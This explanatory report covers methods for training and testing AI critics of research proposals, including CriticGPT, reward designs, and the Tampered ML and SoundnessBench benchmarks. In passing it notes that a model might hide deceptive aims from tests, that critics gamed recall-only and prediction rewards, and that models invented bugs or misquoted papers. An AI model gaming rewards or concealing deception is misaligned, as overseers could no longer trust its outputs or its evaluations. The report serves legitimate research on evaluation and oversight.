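These experiments are less useful for testing whether ACH makes people consider more possibilities, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Some small studies did ask people to think of their own. Dhami and colleagues describe research on 27 junior engineers that provides weak evidence either way. Those using ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those using one of two other techniques.

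Mandel and colleagues argue that if ACH doesn't help with a neat problem, there is no good reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is a fair point about weighing evidence, but it is less convincing about coming up with hypotheses, since in real work the hard part may be thinking of the right explanation.

Heuer's own example is of this kind. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no sign that India was about to test nuclear weapons, and then India tested them. Heuer argued that ACH would have led the agencies to consider that India was hiding its preparations, and to ask whether they could expect to see any evidence if it was. He was writing after the event, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. But the question is useful for alignment researchers, because a model capable of hiding its aims might show no sign of deception when tested.

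### Choosing a test before there are results

Unlike an analyst with a pile of evidence, a critic of a research proposal has to work out which results would be worth having.

This makes ACH's one clear success more relevant. The trained analysts were better at telling which clues were useful, even though they did not use them well. A critic with this skill could improve a proposal before anyone had to weigh the results. The evidence comes from one experiment in which people knew exactly how common each clue was, so it is only a reason to try the idea.

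A critic should drop the method's count of contradictions but could keep four other parts: listing rival explanations for the result the team hopes to get, working out what each one predicts, checking which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and stating in advance what would change its assessment.

The most useful question is which result would distinguish between the rival explanations. Suppose a team thinks the lie detector's probe is as likely to recognise the instruction to lie as it is to recognise lying itself. Under either explanation, the probe has a 90 per cent chance of passing the planned test, so a pass would leave the probability that it recognises lying at 50 per cent.

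Now suppose the team tests the probe on lies that a model told without being instructed to. A probe that detects lying has an 80 per cent chance of passing this test, and one that detects the instruction to lie has a 10 per cent chance.

If it passes: 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 per cent chance that it recognises lying

If it fails: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18 per cent chance

The team learns a lot either way. The numbers are guesses, but the critic doesn't need exact ones to see that the planned test can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing them is more helpful than an objection alone because the team learns which experiment to run instead.

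### Proposals that say what would prove them wrong

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, built a similar requirement into a benchmark called Lit2Test, released in August 2026. A language model reads summaries of four related machine-learning papers and proposes a small experiment. It must fill in six fields:

- a gap or disagreement in the papers;
- a hypothesis;
- the smallest experiment that could test it;
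- the measurement that would decide the matter;
- the result that would support the hypothesis;
- the result that would prove it wrong.

In one set of papers, researchers disagreed about how models should answer questions on long documents. Some had improved the answers by having the model retrieve the relevant passages and then reason about them. Others thought retrieving more passages would be enough. A good experiment would give both methods the same amount of retrieved text and count the unsupported claims in the answers. If the first method's answers contained just as many as the second's, it would have no advantage.

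Four models each wrote a proposal for 200 sets of papers. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the proposals for each set two at a time, for a total of 1,200 pairs. It judged each pair in both orders because model judges often change their verdict when the order of the options changes (position bias). In 250 pairs, it did not pick the same winner both times. Based on the other 950, GPT-5.2 ranked first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge produced the same ranking.

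Wang and colleagues also deliberately damaged some proposals to test whether the judge would detect it. When they put an obvious defect in one field, the judge preferred the undamaged version every time. With subtler defects, it chose the undamaged version in 78 per cent of comparisons when the defect was in the measurement, but in only 54 per cent when it was in the result that would disprove the hypothesis. Harmless wording changes always led to a tie, so the judge was not just reacting to the editing.

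Three computer-science students checked a sample of the comparisons. In 39 cases, a majority of the students chose the same winner and the judge's verdict did not depend on the order of presentation. The majority agreed with the judge in 34 of them. But the students often disagreed with one another, and nobody ran the experiments. The benchmark therefore measures whether a proposal looks testable to its judges, not whether the research would succeed or teach anyone much.

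Naming a result that would prove the hypothesis wrong seems to be more a minimum requirement than a mark of quality. When Wang and colleagues had the judge score each aspect of the proposals separately, this aspect decided only 1 of 180 comparisons, because nearly all the models' proposals named such a result. Naming one in an otherwise identical proposal did not make the judge prefer it either. The choice of measurement and the size of the experiment made more difference.

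The lie-detector team could fill in that field by promising to abandon its hypothesis if the probe scored below 95 per cent. The proposal would then be falsifiable but still have its fatal flaw, because a probe that detected only the instruction could still reach that score. A critic should therefore also check whether the team could get the result it hopes for even if its hypothesis were false.

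## How critics are trained

A team can simply ask a chatbot whether an experiment could succeed even if its hypothesis were false. Developers can also train a model to write better critiques by scoring many of its critiques and making the high-scoring kind more likely. How well this works depends a good deal on the scoring method.

CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that finds bugs in computer code, is a useful first example because OpenAI described each stage of its training. It is now far behind the best models, but later work still uses many of the same methods.

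### Planting bugs and rating critiques

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer containing code, then quotes parts of the code and comments on each. To make training data, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, the original code made several separate lists. The altered code made several references to one list, so editing what looked like one of the lists would change all of them.

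The contractor described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code. OpenAI asked them to use only bugs that this critic missed at least once in three attempts. Nobody enforced the rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it included a trivial or made-up complaint. They also rated its overall quality.

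OpenAI used the overall ratings to train a reward model, which reads a critique and predicts how people would rank it. A reward model can score far more critiques than people can. CriticGPT wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted CriticGPT to make high-scoring critiques more likely. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

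### Searching for longer critiques

Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to make fewer but more reliable comments than ChatGPT, and it could miss more bugs as a result. McAleese and colleagues found a way to get longer critiques without retraining it.

They forced CriticGPT to start quoting a piece of the code, so that it had to find something to say about it. It wrote four versions, and the reward model picked the best two. CriticGPT then extended each of those in four different ways by quoting another piece of code. After four rounds it had written 28 critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and a formula chose one of them:

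Score = reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages quoted

Suppose the reward model gives a critique with two comments a score of 2.0. A critique with five comments scores only 1.4, because some of the extra comments look doubtful.

With a length modifier of 0.1: 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 for the short critique, 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 for the long one

With a length modifier of 0.3: 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 for the short critique, 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9 for the long one

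The lower modifier selects the short critique and the higher one the long critique. A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave averages of two to five comments per critique, and used the one that gave four for most of their tests. They did not know which was best for improving ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant collecting separate training data for each.

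### How well CriticGPT worked

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. Better reviewers might have beaten the models.

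Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who had written them preferred CriticGPT's to a person's more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs, and 63 per cent of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had already noticed. The natural bugs are the fairer test, because CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted ones.

CriticGPT also made up bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. In one test, it pointed out a real security hole but exaggerated several smaller problems in the same code.

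In the human–machine teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own, and they helped mainly by removing false alarms. The teams' critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. They were more comprehensive than the critiques of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of people working alone 60 per cent of the time, no better than the 63 per cent for CriticGPT.

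McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person checked it, and in 24 per cent of cases agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6 per cent that low. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

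The experiment most like judging proposals went badly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Comments from an early critic did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to find one that worked, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. A current model with more time might do better.

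### Why planted bugs made better training data

If OpenAI had asked contractors to rate critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, without planting bugs, many of the answers would have had no serious bug for a critique to find. Contractors might also have been unable to tell whether an obscure objection was right, or might not have noticed what a critique had left out. They might then have chosen whichever critique was better written.

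A planted bug gives them something definite to look for. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, and they agreed considerably more when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on untouched code did much worse, even at finding natural bugs. (GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in that comparison.)

The disadvantage is that a critic learns to find the kinds of bugs people plant. After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT's critiques often left out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

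The experiment also bears on the worry that models may detect flaws without stating them. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to classify code as tampered with or not. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time. A model's yes-or-no verdict is therefore a poor guide to what it could find when writing a critique.

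Developers could plant flaws in research proposals too. For example, they might take a version of the lie-detector proposal that also tests the probe on lies the model told without being instructed to, then delete that test and leave the conclusion unchanged. A rater who knew about the deletion could check in a minute whether a critique identified the missing test.

Training critics this way would be harder for proposals than for code. A contractor who doubts that a bug is real can run the program, but a flaw in a proposal is only as certain as the experts' agreement about it. Someone who thinks instructed lies are good enough would never think to plant their use as a flaw. Raters would also struggle to judge objections to the rest of the proposal, because the original might have unnoticed flaws.

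Flaws in proposals are also often spread across separate passages. The lie detector's fatal flaw, for example, is a mismatch between the test in one paragraph and the conclusion in another. McAleese and colleagues mostly gave CriticGPT short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Many researchers now score only the critic's verdict, so that no one has to rate the critique. The critic explains what is wrong with an answer and then says whether the answer is right, or which of two answers is better. It earns a reward if the verdict is correct, which a computer can check when the right verdict is already known.

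A critic choosing between two options can guess and be right half the time without understanding either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models compare pairs of chatbot replies and checked the reasons behind their correct verdicts. The critique was flawed in 26 per cent of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is unlikely, right answers almost never came from bad reasoning.

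They gave the critic a bonus if its verdict was right and its main points matched those in a critique by a person. To measure the match, they combined precision and recall into a single number called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a human expert's only main point about the lie-detector proposal is that the team instructed the model to lie. If a critic raises that point and one false objection, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. The critic gets the bonus, which requires an F1 above 0.5. A critic that listed three minor flaws and three false objections would get no bonus, because the method ignores trivial points.

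The bonus improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Rewarding recall alone tended to fail because the critic could game the reward. Wang and colleagues also found that models were much better at grading a critique when they could compare it with one written by a person. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 per cent of the time without the human critique and 92 per cent with it. As with the planted bugs, knowing what a good critique should contain helped. But a critic gets no credit for finding a fatal flaw that the human expert missed.

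### Trading precision for recall

Developers can also change how readily a critic objects by changing the size of the rewards. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge answers to mathematics problems. Their standard reward was 0.7 for any correct verdict. In one variation, the model earned 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for accepting a right one.

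Suppose a model thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that an answer is wrong.

Expected reward for rejecting it = 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36

Expected reward for accepting it = 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33

The critic would accept the answer if the rewards were equal, but now it does better by rejecting it, because the threshold for rejecting has fallen from a 50 per cent chance of error to 43 per cent (0.6 ÷ 1.4).

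The effect can be large if the critic is unsure about many cases. Imagine it applied this rule to 100 proposals and its estimates were accurate:

| Critic's estimate that a proposal is flawed | Proposals | Actually flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 14 |
| 45% | 20 | 9 |
| 10% | 60 | 6 |

With equal rewards, the critic rejects the first 20 proposals. Its precision is 70 per cent (14 of 20) and its recall is 48 per cent (14 of 29). With the new rewards, it rejects the first 40, so precision falls to 58 per cent and recall rises to 79 per cent. Reversing the rewards would make the critic more reluctant to object. Yang and colleagues' models shifted in the expected direction under both variations. Their reported precision and recall move in the opposite directions to those in this example, because they are measured for right answers instead of wrong ones.

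The best balance depends on who will use the critic. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT and now uses throughout its own engineering. They wanted it to make only comments that were worth reading:

Value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

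Suppose a comment has a 50 per cent chance of being right and would save two hours if it is right. Checking it takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. Its expected value is 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. A comment about a typo might be certain to be right but save only two minutes, so its value is 2 − 10 = −8 minutes and, by this measure, the critic should leave it out even though the flaw is real.

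Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs so that engineers would trust the comments they received, and the engineers changed their code in response to 53 per cent of those comments. OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible in the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, because false alarms there don't waste anyone's time. A critic that filters thousands of machine-written proposals could likewise be built to catch as many flaws as possible, but one that advises a human team needs to raise few enough false alarms that the team trusts its objections.

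The new reviewer could also read the whole codebase and run code. Even before special training, this helped the model catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms. A critic of proposals might likewise improve if it could read a team's pilot results and earlier papers.

### Rewarding critiques that improve the text

Another approach is to reward a critique if it leads to a better second draft. This requires a judge who can tell which draft is better, but not a known right answer. However, the second draft may be better for reasons unrelated to the critique.

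Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three rewards on creative writing and long research reports. The first scored only the critique's quality. The second scored only whether the revision was better than the original. The third, TAIScore, used a judge to assess together whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that part of the text improved.

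For each text, the critic wrote four critiques and the writer produced a revision based on each. Training then favoured critiques that scored above the average of the four. On a writing benchmark where first drafts scored 72.3, the revisions improved by these amounts:

| Feedback the writer received | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A TAIScore critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 |
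| A much larger critic with no special training | 1.49 |
| A critic rewarded for the critique's quality | 1.90 |
| A critic rewarded for the better revision | 2.11 |
| A critic rewarded with TAIScore | 2.78 |

A writer with no feedback gained almost a point, so nearly half of the second reward's apparent gain would have happened anyway. TAIScore did best, though a language model did all the scoring in the table. In a small blind test, people also preferred the work of a writer trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 prompts, and that of a writer trained with the larger critic on 7.

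Rewarding a critic for improvements to the work it reviews could cause trouble with research proposals. Sometimes the right advice is to abandon the study, which gives the writer nothing to revise. The critic would get a higher reward for suggesting that the team do five training runs instead of one, because the team can easily make that change. Developers would need to reward the critic separately for correctly advising a team to stop.

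### ReCrit's four cases

Criticism can also persuade someone to give up a right answer. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward designed for this problem. ReCrit trains the model that responds to criticism rather than the critic.

The model first answers a science question. It then receives a standard message that disagrees with the answer, supports it, or asks the model to check it. The message contains no new information about the question. The model answers again, and its reward depends on both answers:

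R = 1.0 × (wrong, then right) + 0.6 × (right both times) − 1.0 × (right, then wrong) − 0.1 × (wrong both times)

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model gives the right answer, is asked "are you sure?", and switches to a wrong one.

R = 1.0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 − 1.0 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = −1.0

A reward based only on the final answer would treat a model that changed a correct answer to a wrong one the same as a model that was wrong both times. ReCrit penalises the first model ten times as much as the second.

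The formula also makes the model less likely to change its answer. Suppose the model estimates that its first answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right and a different answer has a 50 per cent chance. A reward based only on the final answer would favour switching.

Expected reward for keeping the first answer = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18

Expected reward for switching = 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

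With these weights, the model should switch only if the new answer is about 45 per cent more likely to be right than the old one (1.6 ÷ 1.1). This offers some protection against false objections, but the model will sometimes keep its old answer even when it estimates that the new one is more likely to be right.

Xu and colleagues tested ReCrit on chemistry, biology and earth science questions with known answers. When rewarded only for the final answer, their larger model corrected 3.9 per cent of its answers after criticism and changed 3.7 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy barely improved. Rewarding the four cases separately raised the first figure to 7.5 per cent and lowered the second to 3.3 per cent. The complete system raised accuracy after criticism from 45 to 56 per cent, though part of that gain came from a separate model that chose the final answer.

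Developers could adapt the four cases to train a critic. They could show its critique to someone who has already judged a proposal, then reward the critic if that person corrects a wrong judgement and penalise it if they abandon a right one. This would discourage persuasive false objections, but only on proposals where the developers already know the right judgement.

### A judge for conceptual arguments

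All these methods need a way to score critiques, and scoring is hardest when nobody can check the answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026) describes a judge for philosophical and strategic arguments, including arguments about AI safety. The judge was trained on expert ratings from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025).

The judge is a version of Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It reads an argument and a critique of it, and rates the critique from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

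If the model were trained only to make this average match the expert's rating, it could match a 6 by putting a one-third chance on 0 and a two-thirds chance on 9, which would treat a fairly good critique as either worthless or perfect. The researchers instead trained the model towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. For a rating of 6 and a standard deviation of one point, the target would be about 40 per cent on 6, 24 per cent each on 5 and 7, and 5 per cent each on 4 and 8. The model is then penalised much less for predicting a rating close to the expert's than for predicting one far from it, which makes sense because experts are often unsure whether a critique deserves a 6 or a 7.

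The researchers measured how often the judge ranked two critiques of the same argument in the wrong order, counting bigger mistakes more heavily. Training closed about half the gap in this error between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. More training might have closed more of it, since in one follow-up the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve.

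Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially those written by models. In one test set, the original Qwen model gave very high ratings to 29 per cent of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, but to only 10 per cent of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it gave very high ratings to none of these critiques.

Qwen may have favored fluent, confident writing. A critic trained to score well with such a judge might learn to sound convincing without finding real flaws. But some of the dataset's model-written critiques were chosen because other AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, so this set may have been unusually likely to mislead judges.

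The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had not just memorised particular phrases. It might still rely on other superficial features that survive rewording. The researchers have not yet used it to train a critic.

### What has been tried on research proposals

None of the methods above has been tested on research proposals. The conceptual reasoning judge comes closest in subject matter, but it rates critiques of arguments, which don't have to propose an experiment.

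*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose between research proposals, using 19,670 pairs of ideas. Some pairs compared ideas from accepted and rejected conference papers, and others compared ideas from papers with many and few citations. In others, an automated process had altered one idea to make it worse in a particular respect. The model gives each idea a score, and training widens the gap between the better idea's score and the worse one's.

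IdeaReward picked the better idea in 67.8 per cent of pairs ranked by peer review and 72.4 per cent of pairs ranked by citations. The best of 23 other systems scored 62.8 and 60.6 per cent, and guessing would score 50. This is a real improvement, but a language model had extracted most of the ideas from finished papers, whose reviewers had seen the results. IdeaReward also outputs only a number, so a team could not learn from it what was wrong with its proposal.

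*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting which of two ideas will do better. Reinforcement learning alone produced incomplete reasoning and attempts to game the reward, so the researchers first trained the model on examples of reasoning. The reward still depended on the prediction, so the model could be rewarded for a correct prediction based on bad reasoning.

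*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a model to predict how much a proposed change would improve another model, without running the experiment. The researchers used these predictions to train the model that writes the proposals, but did not train a critic.

Developers could combine two of these ideas to train a critic of proposals. IdeaReward's data already includes deliberately worsened proposals. If each came with a description of the change, as CriticGPT's planted bugs did, developers could reward a critic for stating the flaw as well as for preferring the better version. They would first have to check that the changes produced flaws like the lie detector's, where every part of the plan looks reasonable but the result would not support the conclusion.

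## Can critics tell a sound experiment from a flawed one?

Planted flaws can test critics as well as train them. Most such tests use finished papers, but two large benchmarks from 2026 use proposals, so the model has to judge an experiment without seeing its results. One benchmark plants the flaws, and the other relies on experts' ratings of real research.

### Errors planted in finished papers

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests that use whole papers. In FLAWS, a model has to find inserted errors that invalidate a paper's claims. PaperAudit-Bench does something similar with long machine-learning papers. SPOT collects real errors from published papers that later needed a correction or a retraction.

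Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did measure them, on clean copies of the papers. It also reports that three leading models, given the same prompt, differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught.

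Many planted errors are contradictions that a patient reader could find by checking one part of the paper against another. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives the example of a paper whose abstract claims a 2.5x speed-up while the results still report 2.25x. The lie-detector proposal has no such contradiction.

### How Tampered ML makes a flawed proposal

Tampered ML, which came out in October 2026, contains 1,858 pairs of proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper. The other is almost identical but has a flaw that would undermine the experiment. The model reads both and picks the sounder one.

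Language models did most of the work of making the pairs. They drew on 981 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had singled out for a talk or a "spotlight" between 2024 and 2026, and followed four steps:

1. A model picks an important experiment from the paper and lists its details, such as the data, controls and measurements. It marks anything the paper leaves out as unspecified, so that it won't invent an answer.
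2. A model turns the list into a proposal. Several checkers compare the list with the paper and the proposal with the list, and a majority must find them faithful.
3. A model plans one flaw and edits the proposal to include it.
4. Further checks remove pairs in which the edit doesn't change the experiment, the reader would need the original paper to find the flaw, or odd wording gives away the altered version.

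A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and a typical edit changes 2 per cent of it, or about 20 words. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, so the scores measure performance on the harder ones.

The flaws fall into eight types. Here are six of them, with invented examples from a lie-detector study:

| Type of flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
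| Confounded comparison | Something else changes along with the thing under study | Every lie comes with an instruction to lie |
| Blocked mechanism | The method never meets the situation it is meant for | The model doesn't know the answers, so it can't lie about them |
| Measurement mismatch | The measurement doesn't fit the claim | The team claims to catch lies but counts only honest answers it clears |
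| Unfair comparison | One method gets an advantage | The team tunes its own probe for a week and a rival's not at all |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite | A theorem's conditions don't hold | The statistics assume separate questions, but many are rewordings of one another |
| Data leakage | The method uses information it shouldn't have | Some test questions also appear in the training set |

Confounded comparisons make up about a fifth of the benchmark, and data leakage about 3 per cent.

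### Checking that the flaws are real

When a model tries to plant a flaw in a proposal, the change it makes may not be a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of proposals, with one reviewer per pair. Reviewers first chose the sounder proposal without knowing which was the original. They then read what had changed and why it was supposed to matter, and rated the flaw as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

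The sample deliberately included many pairs that had defeated three strong models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7):

| Models that solved the pair | Pairs in the benchmark | Valid flaws among those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 52 of 79 |
| One | 229 | 32 of 43 |
| Two | 376 | 44 of 47 |
| All three | 963 | 38 of 41 |

An estimated 86 per cent of the flaws are valid, plus or minus about five points, when each group is weighted by its size in the benchmark. When reviewers rejected a flaw, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative. A perfect judge would therefore lose some points on this benchmark, and a third of the pairs that all three models failed may not have a clear right answer.

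The reviewers' blind choices are harder to interpret. They picked the original in 123 pairs and the altered version in 73, and could not decide on 14. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this as a measure of human ability, since the pairs were unusually hard and the choice was mainly a way to get people to read closely. In 46 of the 73 pairs where reviewers had preferred the altered version, they accepted that its flaw was valid once they read the explanation. The explanations may have helped them recognize real flaws, as good critiques should, or may have sounded confident enough to persuade some of them to accept flaws that weren't serious. With one reviewer per pair, the audit can't separate these two possibilities.

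### Right in one order, wrong in the other

To check for position bias, Ebadian and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. One score counts each answer separately, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A stricter score counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the original both times, so guessing would give 25 per cent. A model that always picked the first proposal would get 50 per cent on the first score and zero on the second.

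Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders on 77.9 per cent of pairs. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer about 8 per cent of pairs and was right on 79.6 per cent of those it answered. Opus 4.6, an older model, got 66 per cent of individual answers right but only 43 per cent of pairs right in both orders. It was right in one order on another 47 per cent and wrong in both on the remaining 10 per cent.

A team can treat this inconsistency as a warning that a verdict may be wrong. If the team asked Opus 4.6 about each pair twice and discarded the verdicts that changed, it would have verdicts on 53 per cent of the pairs, and about 81 per cent of those would be right (43 ÷ 53). A person or a better model would have to judge the other pairs.

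When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the original first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how the model judges the sound one. Another model checked the reasoning behind the correct answers and found that Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw, and why it mattered, in 92 per cent of cases, so these answers were not just luck. Opus 4.6 could therefore explain what was wrong with a proposal and still choose that proposal when the order was reversed.

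### Mistaking detail for rigour

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where a model chose the flawed proposal. The reasoning often mentioned the relevant issue but then gave grounds for dismissing it.

Critics sometimes mistook detail or openness for rigour. In one pair, captions in the altered proposal leaked information to the method. One model called the leak minor and preferred that proposal because it disclosed the leak, which the model rated as better than leaving the procedure unspecified. The benchmark may encourage this error because its original proposals mark missing details as unspecified, while a planted flaw has to be specific.

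Models also mistook common practice for good practice. One defended an altered proposal because it followed the usual approach in its field and called the original less standard. Others repeated the flawed proposal's own justification as evidence. Another claimed to remember the original paper, misquoted it, and chose the version that matched the misquotation.

In another pair, the altered proposal excluded certain failures from a win rate. A model called this a red flag when it read the original first, but praised the exclusion for isolating the effect under study when it read the original second.

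The lie-detector proposal would appeal to a judge with these habits. It gives exact numbers of questions, keeps the usual separate training and test sets, and sets a pass mark in advance. None of these features fixes the proposal's flaw, which is that it relies on instructed lies.

### What happens when the model gets a hint

If models notice flaws but give them too little weight, a different question might help. Ebadian and colleagues tried four kinds of hint on 896 pairs that at least one of the three strong models had failed:

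- They told the model that one proposal contained a planted flaw and asked which.
- They also told it the type of flaw.
- They gave it separate reviews of each proposal, with objections sorted into critical, notable and minor, but didn't reveal that either had a planted flaw.
- They combined all of these.

Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved when told that a flaw existed, and improved most when also told its type. The separate reviews helped both models, especially Opus 4.7, which did best with all the hints together. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers selected pairs that models had got wrong on a single attempt, and the models might have got a few right on a second attempt without a hint.

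Nobody knows in advance what type of flaw a real proposal has, but a critic could check for each type in turn. It is also easy to have one model list and rank objections before another gives a verdict. Telling a critic that a flaw exists is riskier, because a critic that expects a flaw in a single sound proposal may well invent one. Believing the hint could not cause a false alarm in these pairs, since one proposal in each pair really was flawed.

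More thinking also helped every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested at different levels of effort, though with diminishing returns. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

### When there is nothing to compare with

A funder usually has one version of a proposal, not a sound copy and a flawed copy to compare. Ebadian and colleagues therefore took a sample of 1,000 pairs and had models score each proposal alone, three times, from 0 to 100. A model got full credit for a pair if the original's average score was higher, and half credit if the averages tied.

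Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the two directly. Opus 5 was still the best at 68.8 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.6, where guessing would give 50. More detailed scoring instructions didn't close the gap. Solving a pair in one test only weakly predicted solving it in the other, so a model's success at comparing proposals is a poor guide to which flaws it will catch in a proposal on its own.

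Even this test is easier than deciding whether to approve a proposal. Suppose a model gives the original 74 and the altered version 72. It ranks the pair correctly, but any score from 70 to 89 counts as sound on its scale, so a funder following the scale would approve both.

### Real proposals and real ratings

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests which proposals critics approve. The benchmark, first released in May 2026, contains 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. The proposals contain no planted flaws.

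The researchers started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness, which reviewers rate separately from novelty and presentation. They counted papers with an average soundness of 3 or more out of 4 as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and dropped the rest. A model then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

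The conference reviewers had seen the results, so they might have marked a paper down because its experiment failed, which no critic could have known from the proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone.

The published percentages imply that these experts judged about 241 of the 327 papers unsound and agreed with the conference reviewers on about 260, or 80 per cent. Chance would produce about 56 per cent agreement, so the actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect, even though the researchers had already removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed. In most of the disputed cases, the reviewers had found the paper sound and the experts, who saw only the plan, had found it unsound.

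### Standard and harsh instructions

Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt's instructions were to act as an expert reviewer, reason step by step, and call the proposal "low" if it had a vague hypothesis, missing controls or fundamental flaws, or "high" if it had a clear hypothesis and rigorous experiments. The harsh prompt's instructions were to apply a strict filter, choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was compelling, and prefer "low" whenever information was incomplete.

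In the table, a model "approves" a proposal if it calls it high:

| Model | Standard: unsound approved | Standard: sound approved | Harsh: unsound approved | Harsh: sound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 97% | 28% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 99% | 61% | 76% |
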